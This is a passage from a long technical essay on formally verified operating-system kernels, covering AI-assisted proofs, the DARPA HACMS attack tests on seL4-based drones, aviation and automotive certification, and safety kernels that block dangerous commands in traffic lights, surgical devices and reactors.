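The two researchers spent less than one person-year verifying xv6, even assuming they both worked on it full time, and that includes building the proof framework. They found 11 bugs, some of which would have crashed the kernel. xv6 was not designed for verification, and it contains a file system, which seL4 does not have.

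The result covers some of seL4's gaps but has others of its own. The theorem restricts what the system may do but doesn't require it to do anything, so a kernel that hung forever would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't rule out leaks between processes. The work still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and worked closely with the agents on the intermediate specifications. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper.

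*SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. One researcher and a team of AI agents built and verified it in four weeks. An agent wrote the first engine in under two hours, and the first RISC-V version, which had more features and a proof, took about ten working days. Verification was still the larger part of the work, but it took days rather than years.

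Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project, a collaboration with the company Theorem that Zeldovich also worked on. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), the team turned existing tests, which feed random inputs to a program, into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. This is much weaker than functional correctness, because a library that returned the wrong answer without failing could still pass. However, the method required no new specification for each library, and it uncovered hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

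In July 2026, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* estimated that reproving seL4 with AI would cost $0.9–1.8 million, based on 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals at $12.60 each, the average cost of a benchmark problem. That would already be competitive with the salaries for 11 person-years of expert work. The true cost could be lower, since benchmark problems may be harder than routine steps in a kernel proof.

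These proofs have made checking the specification a larger share of the work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them". In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. A proof checker checks those lines, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, more than twice the length of seL4. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) likewise argues that specification has become the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the evidence supports them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official RISC-V model on which their proof relied. In *Lean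 proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes finding a buffer overflow in software that supports a verified compression program but was not covered by the proof.

AI agents also still depend on being given part of the proof. As *SeVerus* removed more of the existing proof around each task, all three models it tested succeeded less often and cost more.

Small kernels are still needed even if proofs take less effort. If effort grows with the square of size, cutting it a hundredfold allows a specification only ten times as large. A kernel of tens of millions of lines is thousands of times larger than seL4, so by the same rule it would take millions of times the effort. Nobody has shown whether the rule holds for AI agents, and verifying the 123 libraries didn't test it, because the team could verify each one separately. A small kernel also has a short specification,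 which people still have to read themselves.

### Correct kernels and unsafe systems

A kernel can be correct while the machine it controls is dangerous. Anjana Rajan, head of the company Atalanta, told the summit that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". If the drone's flight-control software swaps left and right, for example, seL4 will deliver the wrong motor command exactly as specified. If the designer mistakenly gives the radio partition a capability for the motors, the integrity theorem does not rule out the radio using it, because the radio then has the authority.

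The objection is right about what a kernel proof establishes, but the proof also makes the programs running on the kernel easier to verify. Reliable isolation lets a verifier analyse only flight control and the messages it may receive. Otherwise the verifier must also consider every other program on the computer, since any of them might overwrite flight control's memory. Most components in one LionsOS design have fewer than 500 lines of code. Under the square rule, by which verification effort grows with the square of code size, verifying twenty separate 500-line components would take a twentieth of the effort of verifying one 10,000-line program. Heiser expects a comprehensive verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027.

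Tools can also catch a misplaced capability. *seL4 in Australia* describes a system in which the designer draws the components and their permitted connections. The tools work out which capabilities each component needs and prove that these allow only the connections in the drawing. They then generate the start-up code that distributes the capabilities. Proving that this code is correct is a separate task, which Proofcraft has only begun for 64-bit Arm.

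Drivers are harder to verify because their correctness depends on devices that manufacturers often document badly. Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois told the summit how his team verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C, for which they had to reconstruct the device's behaviour from an Intel datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warned that such datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and his group instead derives the specification from the hardware design. This works for their own open-source chip, but few manufacturers publish their designs.

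The xv6 project connected a kernel proof to behaviour a user can see. One of its theorems covers the kernel, the command shell and several small programs together. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. An equivalent theorem for a drone would have to cover the motors, the sensors and the wind, and someone would first have to define which movements are safe.

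## Kernels in drones, aircraft and cars: attacks, use and certification

The drone in the earlier sections closely resembles a real one. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which paid engineers to rebuild the software of several vehicles and other specialists to try to break into them. HACMS probably provides the best public evidence of how well a verified kernel withstands attack.

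By then, researchers had shown how easily an attacker could take over a car. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage took one over in 2011 with a doctored song that exploited a bug in the CD player. Because all the car's internal networks were connected, the CD player gave access to every other computer in the car. In 2015, two other researchers remotely disabled a Jeep's transmission on a highway, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

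### Two aircraft and a team of attackers

The HACMS air team worked on a hobby quadcopter, which all the researchers could study, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. In its final form, each aircraft had two computers. The flight computer read the sensors and moved the controls, while the mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera.

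Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) is the attackers' final report. Draper led the team, and the company Assured Information Security did most of the penetration testing. The attackers had the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each test. They could not touch the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

Before the rebuild, the attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attackers also compromised the Little Bird helicopter's software within an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. They could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

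### Moving old software into compartments

The Little Bird's mission software consisted of 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. Boeing's engineers moved it onto seL4 in stages, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, present in simplified form:

1. The engineers put the whole application, including its copy of Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, but it gave them a working system to start from.
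2. They split the application among several virtual machines and allowed only the communication that each one needed. A separate component gave the virtual machines shared access to the network.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground station, as small programs that run directly on seL4. Most of this code was in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors such as writing past the end of an array. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine.
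4. They worked out what an attacker could do from each component. A hijacked network component could tamper with packets, but the encryption component would reject them. A hijacked camera could send false data to the mission software, which checks what it receives.

The rebuilt software also checked each ground station's identity and permissions, since a station might be allowed to point the camera but not to steer. If the helicopter was about to leave a permitted rectangle, a geofence made it circle inside the rectangle.

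The analysis in step 4 was informal. It relied on isolation that seL4's proofs guaranteed, but no proof covered the security of the whole system. Because of the hardware on board, the flight computer ran VxWorks instead of seL4. VxWorks is a commercial operating system without proofs like seL4's. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

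The team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. In the first phase, the quadcopter had a single processor and ran a simpler operating system, so the first test after the rebuild tested the new code and its authentication checks. The team added seL4 and a separate mission computer in the second phase.

### What the attackers reached

| Test | Starting point | What the attackers achieved |
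|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft, before the rebuild | Remote access | Full control |
| Quadcopter, end of phase 1 | Remote access | No way in |
| Both aircraft, end of phase 2 | Administrator rights in the camera's Linux virtual machine | Destroyed the quadcopter's camera software but could not leave the virtual machine |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device | Compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe operation |
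| Quadcopter in flight, April 2017 | Wi-Fi access to the camera's virtual machine | Crashed the virtual machine but could not read the encryption keys |

The phase 2 test is the most informative about the kernel. Linux has many bugs, so the organisers assumed that a capable attacker would eventually take over the camera software, and they gave the attackers control of it from the start. To reach the flight controls from there, the attackers would have had to go through seL4 or one of the declared channels. They spent six weeks looking for a way through and did not find one.

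In the February 2017 flight, the rebuilt software stopped a virus on the USB device from spreading beyond the data logger to the other mission software. It also stopped the malicious camera software from diverting the helicopter into airspace that the organisers had declared off limits for the test.

Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes the quadcopter demonstration held two months later. In the first flight, the quadcopter ran an insecure version of its software. The attackers broke out of the virtual machine, replaced the encryption keys and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". In the second flight, with the secure version, they found only blank memory where the keys had been. They then started a program that copies itself endlessly, which crashed the virtual machine and the camera with it. The operator kept control throughout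 and restarted the camera within seconds. The flights illustrate the benefit of isolation but do not measure it, because the organisers knew the insecure version contained an exploitable flaw.

### What a failed attack can show

The builders and the attackers summarised the results differently. Cofer and colleagues wrote that the attackers found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. Draper Laboratory praised an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but reported that vulnerabilities remained. One of the aircraft had violated its geofence, and the attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modelled how quickly the vehicle could slow down.

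These accounts are compatible if "vulnerability" means an error in the code. The attackers' final assessment, as Cofer and colleagues quote it, found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. Draper classed the geofence and braking problems as weaknesses in the specification, meaning that the designers had asked for the wrong behaviour. The distinction is useful to engineers, but either kind of fault could injure someone in the vehicle's path. DARPA's statement that nobody has yet hacked the system also holds only if specification weaknesses are excluded.

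The organisers also excluded radio jamming from the tests, along with many other aspects of communications security, where Draper did find weaknesses. The designers assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, so an attacker who stole an operator's identity would have succeeded. Six weeks is also short compared with the years a government could spend on an important target. As Anderson's panel recognised in 1972, a failed break-in does not prove that a system is secure. The evidence from HACMS is strongest on isolation between components, where the tests and the proofs agree.

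The tests were not evidence of flight safety. DARPA describes the team as confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots, but a safety pilot on the Little Bird could switch off the autonomous system at any time. According to Rockwell Collins, this made the flights safe whatever the new software did, and allowed the helicopter to fly under rules for experimental, optionally piloted aircraft. Klein and colleagues report that the safety pilot did not touch the controls during the February 2017 flight. This is encouraging, but one uneventful flight provides almost no evidence of a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

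In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it. The organisers had disabled it from flying. Nobody took it over, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Contestants could still break into the camera software, as in the earlier tests. The challenge brought in new attackers, but it is weaker evidence than the six-week tests because a convention is short and attackers with the most valuable techniques have little reason to reveal them there.

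### Kernels in service in 2026

QNX is far more widespread than any verified kernel. Nils Brand of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE writes in an abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit that QNX is in more than 275 million cars. This figure counts every car with QNX, whether it runs the brakes or the dashboard. In aviation, manufacturers can buy kernels built for certification, such as VxWorks 653 and INTEGRITY-178.

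seL4 has a smaller and more specialised market. The Chinese carmaker NIO uses it in SkyOS, the operating system for its cars, but many of the other known users work in defence. Heiser (2021), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, lists a secure communication device in use by the Australian and British armed forces. *seL4 in Australia* adds that such a device had approval to handle information classified up to "secret". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016 and now builds products on it.

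MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have created Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software, a platform that runs on Magnetite, an operating system built on seL4. The company DornerWorks is adding a virtual machine that can run a satellite's existing software, so that engineers can move applications to the new platform one at a time. This is the method used on Little Bird, with the advantage that the satellite has a complete working system at every stage.

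Other projects are at an earlier stage. ABB, which makes protection and control equipment for power grids and transport, has evaluated seL4 for running safety functions beside less critical software. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes work at Collins Aerospace on a mission computer for small unmanned aircraft. DornerWorks has put seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings.

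Even a verified kernel needs security updates, because flaws in code outside its proofs can still affect security. In the second half of 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced version 17.0.0, which fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs do not cover. These problems, some of which Anthropic had reported, do not contradict the proofs. The Foundation recommended that all users upgrade because some of the changes affect security.

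### What certification requires

DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, has 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic. Many of them concern how developers turn the aircraft's requirements into code. Suppose the drone's designers require that radio software can never alter a motor command. They must turn this into requirements for the kernel, show that the kernel's design meets those requirements, and trace each one to code and tests. They also need evidence about planning, change control and quality assurance.

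A formal proof can supply part of this evidence. The DO-333 supplement explains how developers may use formal methods. It requires a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, a sound method of analysis and a justification for every assumption. seL4's proofs state their assumptions explicitly, which helps, but someone still has to justify them for the computer in a particular aircraft, including those about the hardware and the start-up code.

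The proof software needs approval too. Under another supplement, DO-330, a tool that replaces other checks on level A software must reach the fourth of five qualification levels, where the first is the strictest. In *seL4 Proofs & Certification*, the seL4 Foundation says it knows of nobody who has yet qualified Isabelle/HOL for DO-178C, but it expects the tool to meet the requirements because a small core checks every step of every proof. This is plausible, but a manufacturer would have to do the qualification work and persuade the certification authority.

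Cars have a different standard, ISO 26262. It grades each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A to D. Sudden loss of braking at speed would probably be graded ASIL D, because it can be fatal, drivers brake on every journey, and they can do little if the brakes fail.

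ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for ASIL C and D but does not require it. Its definition of the term requires only the specification to be formal, so a manufacturer can meet the recommendation by testing the code against that specification. seL4's proofs go much further than the definition requires.

The Foundation concludes that seL4 offers more assurance than the highest levels of these standards require. This is fair for the evidence that the kernel's code matches its specification. But a certifier judges a whole product, including its drivers, applications, particular processor and the manufacturer's procedures for changing any of them. The kernel proof does not cover these, so a product with a faultless kernel can still fail certification. The standards also accept evidence other than formal proof, so a certified kernel may not have one.

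Suppliers are trying to fill this gap. Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, has written a safety manual for building certifiable products on that system. In the manual's example, one part of the software runs a machine and another stops the machine if a person comes too close. The manual explains how to protect the part that stops the machine from corrupted memory, faulty inputs and crashes elsewhere. ABB has looked at how to update non-critical software without disturbing the certified functions, because recertifying the whole product after every security fix would be slow and expensive.

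Regulators have been reluctant to require proofs. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 summit described a deadlock in which authorities wait for the technology to mature, while companies won't invest in it until there is a market. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, may help to break the deadlock. The Act relies on detailed technical standards, and June Andronick of Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation reported that the draft for operating systems now includes formal verification as a way to show correctness, integrity and confidentiality. Before this change, the makers of a verified kernel would have had to produce weaker evidence as well, such as the results of a tool that scans code for memory errors. Andronick proposed the change and stands to benefit from it, but accepting stronger evidence in place of weaker is sensible.

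### The case for Linux

Some engineers and companies want to use Linux itself in safety-critical products. They include the members of ELISA, an open-source project for this purpose, and Red Hat, which offers a Linux-based operating system for vehicles. Modern cars need graphics, networking and machine learning, and most of the software for these already runs on Linux. Moving it to a small certified kernel is expensive, and the software may perform quite differently there.

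Codethink, a British software company that contributes to ELISA, has proposed a way to build a safety case for Linux. Linux has no formal specification, so the engineers first describe what one particular product needs from it. They work backwards from possible accidents to the behaviour that could cause them, and write a test for each requirement. They run the tests on the current kernel and on up to 1,000 earlier releases to see whether the behaviour has been stable. They also insert faults to check that the tests and safety mechanisms catch them, and overload the system to see whether other programs can interfere.

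This approach is worth taking seriously. DO-178C and ISO 26262 also rely heavily on evidence about process, and most certified kernels have no public correctness proof. Linux has very many users who find and report faults. Its developers also firmly prohibit changes that break existing applications, so tests of its external behaviour stay useful for longer.

The main objection is that tests of this kind cannot show that failure rates are very low. If all 1,000 releases passed a test and were independent samples, an engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of releases would fail it. But neighbouring releases share most of their code, so the evidence is weaker, and it covers only the situations that somebody thought to test.

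Use on the road provides much more data. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours in a year. They would need about eight years without a failure to reach the three billion hours that would support aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A target ten times less strict would take about ten months. A large manufacturer could achieve this, but only if the software stays the same, the cars meet representative conditions and somebody notices every failure. Codethink expects the software to change many times during a product's life, and each change makes the earlier record weaker evidence for the new version.

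Linux's size makes the problem worse, because its many drivers run with full privilege. Tests at the boundary between Linux and its applications may never trigger a mistake in a driver, whereas an attacker can search for one. Codethink accepts that specifying and checking Linux's internals would be impractical. It assumes that its proposed tests can provide enough evidence without this work, and lists that assumption as untested.

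The case for Linux is stronger when safety does not depend on Linux alone. Codethink's method lets engineers enforce some requirements from outside Linux, for example with a separate hardware timer that resets the computer if the software stops responding. On the Little Bird, Linux ran only the less critical functions, so it could fail completely without affecting the flight. If Linux must also steer, a separate component must be able to detect and block dangerous commands.

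## Safety kernels that refuse dangerous commands

A safety kernel blocks dangerous commands. It must sit between the control software and the motors, valves or lamps so that every command passes through it. Like a reference monitor, it checks every request, but its rules concern a command's physical effects rather than who may read or change which data.

### Rushby's two conditions

In the 1983 conference paper "Design for Safe Software", Nancy Leveson and three colleagues considered using kernels for safety. At a symposium in Glasgow in 1986, John Rushby asked which properties other than security a kernel could guarantee. His answer, published as *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989), was that a kernel can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which the system does something it must not do.

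Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out the formal version. Let P be a safety rule, written as a statement that is either true or false at any moment. Let op be the set of operations that software can perform, inside or outside the kernel, and op\* the set of all finite sequences of those operations. The kernel enforces P if

∀α ∈ op\*: P(α)

In words, P holds after every sequence of operations α, however foolish or malicious the software that chose it. Two conditions must be met:

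1. The kernel controls the variables that P mentions.
2. Nothing outside the kernel can make P false.

On the drone from the earlier sections, the rule "no motor command exceeds 80% power" can meet the first condition, because the kernel handles every motor command. The rule "the drone never rises above 120 metres" cannot meet it, because a gust can lift the drone whatever the kernel does. The kernel could instead refuse commands to climb whenever the altimeter reads more than 110 metres. Engineers would have to argue separately that this keeps the drone below 120 metres, since that also depends on the altimeter, the motors and the wind.

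The second condition fails if the flight-control software can write directly to the motors' registers or overwrite the kernel's memory. An underlying microkernel or separation kernel can prevent both.

Some designs that engineers have called safety kernels don't meet these conditions. Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, point out that many only offer services, such as a routine for shutting a device down safely, which help only if the application uses them properly. A kernel in Rushby's sense enforces its rules regardless of what the application does.

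### Why a kernel cannot make software act

Rushby's formula shows why a kernel that refuses commands cannot prevent faults of omission, which are failures to do something that must be done. The sequences in op\* include the empty one, in which the software does nothing. If P requires an action, such as "every light turns green within two minutes", then doing nothing eventually violates P, and the kernel never receives a command it could refuse.

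Engineers can sometimes turn a duty into a prohibition that a kernel can enforce. For example, the duty to keep a reactor's cooling pump running can become a rule against raising the reactor's power unless the pump is running. Ammann mentions the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose accidents involved a mismatch between the strength of the beam and the position of a turntable. A kernel could have refused to fire the beam unless the two matched. This works because the machine is harmless until someone switches on the beam. It works less well for a car already moving towards a wall, where the danger grows without any further command.

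A kernel can also act on its own. For example, it could use a timer to set traffic lights flashing if the control software has sent no commands for two minutes. But it then needs processor time even when the rest of the software malfunctions, and it contains some control code. If it took over all the control software's functions, it would no longer be small.

### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann tested Rushby's idea on traffic lights, which have simple rules but complex software. A controller has to respond to road sensors, network messages, a front panel and emergency vehicles that demand right of way. Its source code can exceed 10 megabytes. In a study Ammann cites, most versions of a traffic-light program had hidden safety faults.

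The kernel holds a list of directions whose traffic could collide. It records the colour of each light, the time of its last change, the operating mode and any current error. For each direction, a traffic engineer chooses a yellow time of 3 to 25.5 seconds to warn drivers that red is coming, and a red-clearance time of 0 to 25.5 seconds to let vehicles leave the junction before conflicting traffic starts.

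The traffic-light controller has three modes. In normal operation, the lights go through green, yellow and red. In automatic flash, each light flashes red or yellow or stays dark, and at least one of any two conflicting lights is red. The controller starts in the third mode, start-up flash, and also uses it for errors. It can enter start-up flash from any other mode at any time, so it can always reach a safe state.

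Ammann's rule P has four parts:

1. In normal operation and automatic flash, at least one of any two conflicting lights is red.
2. Outside start-up flash, a light may leave red only after the clearance time of every conflicting direction has passed.
3. In normal operation, a light may leave yellow only after its full yellow time.
4. After an error, the lights stay in start-up flash for a minimum period, which the engineer sets between 6 and 16 seconds.

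The rest of the software can change the lights only by calling one of seven operations, and the kernel checks each call before carrying it out.

| Operation | When the kernel allows it |
|---|---|
| Turn a light yellow | The light is green |
| Turn a light red | The light has been yellow for its full yellow time |
| Turn a light green | The light is red, and every conflicting light has been red for its clearance time |
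| Begin automatic flash | Every light has been red for its clearance time |
| Report an error | Always; the lights go to start-up flash |
| Clear an error | The minimum flash period has passed |
| Begin normal operation | The lights are in automatic flash, or in start-up flash with no error; they all start red |

The first four operations also require normal operation.

Suppose the east–west light is green, with a yellow time of 4 seconds and a clearance time of 2 seconds. After the software turns the light yellow, the kernel refuses to turn it red for 4 seconds. It also refuses to turn the north–south light green until the east–west light has been red for 2 seconds. North–south traffic therefore waits at least 6 seconds from the start of the yellow.

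To show that P always holds, Ammann looks for the operations that could break each part. For example, only turning a light green or beginning automatic flash can make it leave red outside start-up flash. Both operations check the clearance times first, so part 2 holds after any sequence of calls. This works because code outside the kernel cannot write to the kernel's variables. Ammann's proofs are informal, but the analysis exposed an unstated assumption that no direction is listed as conflicting with itself. If one were, its light could never leave red.

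### The kernel and the external monitor

Traffic lights already had a safety device outside the controller, the Malfunction Management Unit. It monitors the controller's outputs and forces the lights into a safe state if it detects conflicting signals or delays that are too short. Ammann gives two reasons for adding a kernel inside the controller.

One difference is that the kernel enforces the delays for the particular junction, while the external monitor applies the same minimum of 2.6 seconds everywhere. That minimum has to be low because drivers won't tolerate long waits at every junction. If a software fault lets north–south traffic go after 5 seconds in the example above, the monitor accepts the change, but the kernel rejects it because this junction needs 6 seconds.

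The other reason is that the kernel stops a bad command before it reaches the lamps, so drivers may never notice. The kernel can also log the refusal as evidence of a software fault. If the external monitor intervenes instead, engineers can't tell as easily whether the software or a short circuit caused the fault.

But the external monitor is still necessary because a short circuit can light two conflicting green lamps while the kernel's records show one of them as red. P then still holds for the variables in the kernel's memory, which are all it controls, but not for the junction itself.

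Ammann also applies the kernel to a faulty program that Leveson, Stephen Cha and Timothy Shimeall analysed in 1991. The program turns the east–west light yellow, waits one second, then turns it red and the north–south light green. When it later gives way to east–west traffic, it turns the north–south light straight from green to red. Ammann notes that the kernel would catch this step because the north–south light was never yellow. The kernel would intervene even earlier, because the east–west light is yellow for one second, less than the three-second minimum.

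After the kernel refuses that early call, the east–west light stays yellow, so the kernel also refuses to turn the north–south light green. The program's remaining calls fail, and nobody gets a green light until the program tries again. The kernel has prevented a collision but stopped the junction from working, and Ammann regards interrupted service as a safety concern too. The paper leaves open what should follow a refusal, such as returning an error code or keeping a record for engineers. Switching to start-up flash would be better for drivers than a permanent yellow.

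### A brain-surgery device and a research reactor

Ammann's paper shows that a kernel is feasible for one application. John Knight and Kevin Wika, at the University of Virginia, investigated whether a single design could work for many applications. They studied the university's 2-megawatt research reactor and the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, an experimental brain surgery device that uses six superconducting electromagnets around the head to steer a small magnet through the brain to a tumour or other target. X-ray cameras track the magnet.

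Knight and Wika found 42 safety rules for the surgical device and, in a preliminary count, 43 for the reactor. Their examples demand quite different things of a kernel:

| Rule | System | What the kernel must do |
|---|---|---|
| The current requested for a coil is between −100 and +100 amps | Surgery | Refuse the command |
| An X-ray source has been off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on | Surgery | Refuse the command |
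| Control rods withdraw no faster than 1.5 mm per second | Reactor | Refuse the command |
| If the magnet moves faster than 2 mm per second, coil currents go to zero | Surgery | Read a sensor and issue a command |
| If cooling flow falls below 3,400 litres a minute, the reactor shuts down | Reactor | Read a sensor and issue a command |
| The software adjusts the regulating rod at least once a second, according to power output | Reactor | Make the adjustment, or notice that it is missing and shut down |

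Only the first three rules fit the simple model of a kernel that refuses commands. The rule about the magnet's speed must be reworded to meet Rushby's first condition, because the kernel controls the current it requests but not the magnet. It can guarantee that it commands zero current whenever the latest measured speed is above 2 mm per second. Whether the magnet then stops in time depends on the cameras and the coils. The last rule requires an action, so a kernel that fulfilled it would be partly controlling the reactor.

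One of the surgical rules shows how a small kernel can check a much more complicated program. Before moving the magnet, the software has to calculate currents for six coils that will produce the desired force. Knight explains in *Safety Analysis* that this calculation is very complex, but finding the force that given currents produce is simple. The kernel can do the simple calculation and compare the result with the movement the operator requested. If the directions differ by more than 5 degrees, the magnet must not move. An error in the complex calculation, whatever its cause, then does no harm unless the wrong currents produce a force in nearly the right direction.

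Knight and Wika used fault trees to sort the rules. These diagrams trace a possible accident back through the failures that could cause it. Although the two machines have little in common, their trees followed the same pattern, and their rules fell into the same twelve classes. The rules differed mostly in details such as the limits on speed or current, which suggested that engineers could reuse a kernel and supply those details as parameters.

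The prototype kernel enforced the six of the twelve classes of rules that were closest to the devices. These include rules about the operation of the whole system, device failures and software errors. The kernel did not enforce rules about the operator's input, configuration data or the information shown to the operator. Knight and Wika judged that enforcing these would bring less benefit and make the kernel more expensive, slower and harder to check.

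Leaving out those classes keeps the kernel small but leaves some dangers uncovered. Knight's *Software Development for Safety-Critical Medical Applications* lists, among other hazards, a display that shows the magnet in the wrong place on an image of the patient's brain. A surgeon misled by such a display might request a harmful movement. The kernel would confirm that the currents produce the requested movement and allow it.

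The researchers then generated a kernel for the surgical device automatically from a formal specification of the rules. Knight reports "excellent performance" in tests. Wika's *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995), a doctoral dissertation on the project, concludes that a kernel can feasibly enforce a significant set of rules, those directly related to the operation of devices. The claim is suitably limited, since two machines, both studied by the same researchers, are too few to establish that the twelve classes cover safety-critical systems in general.

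### Protecting the kernel from its neighbours

Knight at first planned to run the safety kernel directly on the hardware, without an operating system. Work on the surgical device made this look unrealistic, because the device needed displays, networks and much purchased software. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) instead describes a kernel that must run alongside a lot of software that is unreliable or of unknown quality. *Enforcing safety policies in advanced digital reactor control systems* (1994) accordingly claims that the reactor's rules will hold whatever "the majority of the software" does, provided the kernel itself works. The remaining software, including any code the kernel relies on for sensor readings or processor time, belongs to the trusted computing base.

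ELISA (2026), the Linux safety project, reports on a design for a medical robot in which an independent observer runs on its own processor core. If the robot drifts out of position or receives an unsafe command, the observer deactivates it. Because the core is separate, the observer can keep running when the main controller crashes or gets stuck. The design protects well against accidental faults but less well against an attacker, since programs on other cores can slow the observer down through the shared cache and memory, as experiments by Bechtel and Yun showed.

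### Wrong and missing rules

A safety kernel that works perfectly will still enforce a bad rule. Ammann calls finding the right rules crucial but leaves it outside the paper's scope, and Rushby warned in his survey that even a system that operates correctly can have serious consequences if its requirements are flawed.

Knight describes two accidents in which the requirements or the assumptions behind them were at fault. In one, a pilot's input during a ground test caused an aircraft to raise its landing gear while standing on it. In the other, a missile stayed clamped to an F-18 fighter's wing after the missile's engine ignited, and the aircraft went out of control. The designers had made a wrong assumption about how long the engine needed to reach full thrust.

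A kernel could have prevented the first accident with a rule against raising the gear while the wheels carry the aircraft's weight, but only if someone had thought to include that rule. In the second accident, a kernel that used the designers' figure for the engine would have enforced the wrong timing.

Knight responds by defining software as safe if it complies with its safety specification, and by making systems engineers responsible for that specification. In one of his examples, an aircraft is about to land at 128 knots, 180 feet up and 1,027 feet from its touchdown point, with a 15-knot headwind and its flaps at 30%, when the computer commands it to raise its nose. Programmers are not trained to judge whether this is a hazard, which is why he gives the responsibility to systems engineers. The definition is useful for assigning responsibility, but software that complies with its specification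 can still kill someone.

Ammann's rules have a small gap of this kind. Ammann says that a light must be yellow before it turns red, to warn drivers. The operation for turning a light red checks this, but none of the four parts of P requires it. Part 3 sets only how long a yellow light must last. A programmer could change the kernel to let lights go straight from green to red and still prove P. The published kernel behaves correctly because its operations are stricter than P.

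A kernel's rules can also be too strict. Ammann's first draft of the kernel enforced the minimum green time that traffic engineers set. But cutting a green light short endangers nobody as long as yellow and red clearance follow, and the controller has to cut it short when an ambulance approaches. Ammann therefore removed the check and left minimum green times to the ordinary software. Every rule in a kernel needs this kind of scrutiny because the rest of the software cannot bypass a mistaken one.

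Systematic methods reduce the risk of missing a rule. A designer can use Knight and Wika's twelve classes as a checklist and notice, for example, that no rules cover device failures. Cha (1991), in *A Safety-Critical Software Design and Verification Technique*, works backwards from a system's safety requirements to derive constraints for each critical part of the software. But those requirements may be incomplete, because no method can show that a list of hazards is complete. Knight and Wika had counted 43 rules for a reactor and expected to find more as their analysis continued.

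### When refusing a command is dangerous

Designers can treat flashing as a safe state for traffic lights, zero coil current for the surgical device, and shutdown for the research reactor. Knight considers reduced or no service acceptable in many medical devices, as long as nobody gets hurt. Stopping still takes care, because the surgical device's hazards include shutting down the coils incorrectly after one fails.

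In other systems, doing nothing causes the accident. Knight cites a computer-controlled chemical reactor in which the computer responded to a mechanical alarm by keeping all its controls fixed. The reactor overheated and was seriously damaged. A safety kernel that refused every change after an alarm would have had the same effect. A kernel for such a plant needs to let the right commands through or increase the cooling itself.

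A kernel may also refuse a command that a person has good reason to give. The Airbus A320's flight computers can override pilot commands that the software classifies as dangerous. Cha reports that some computer scientists objected, arguing that pilots should have the final say, especially in emergencies. Their worry is reasonable, because designers choose limits for the situations they foresee, and a damaged aircraft may need a manoeuvre that would be reckless in an undamaged one. But a pilot under stress can make the mistake the limit is meant to prevent, so neither arrangement is safer in every case.

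Ammann notes that a traffic light controller may reject a request to change a light when it arrives over the network but accept the same request from a person at the front panel. The person can see the junction, and a distant attacker cannot easily reach the panel. But if the kernel lets the panel bypass its rules, it no longer guarantees P for every sequence of operations, and P then depends partly on whoever uses the panel.

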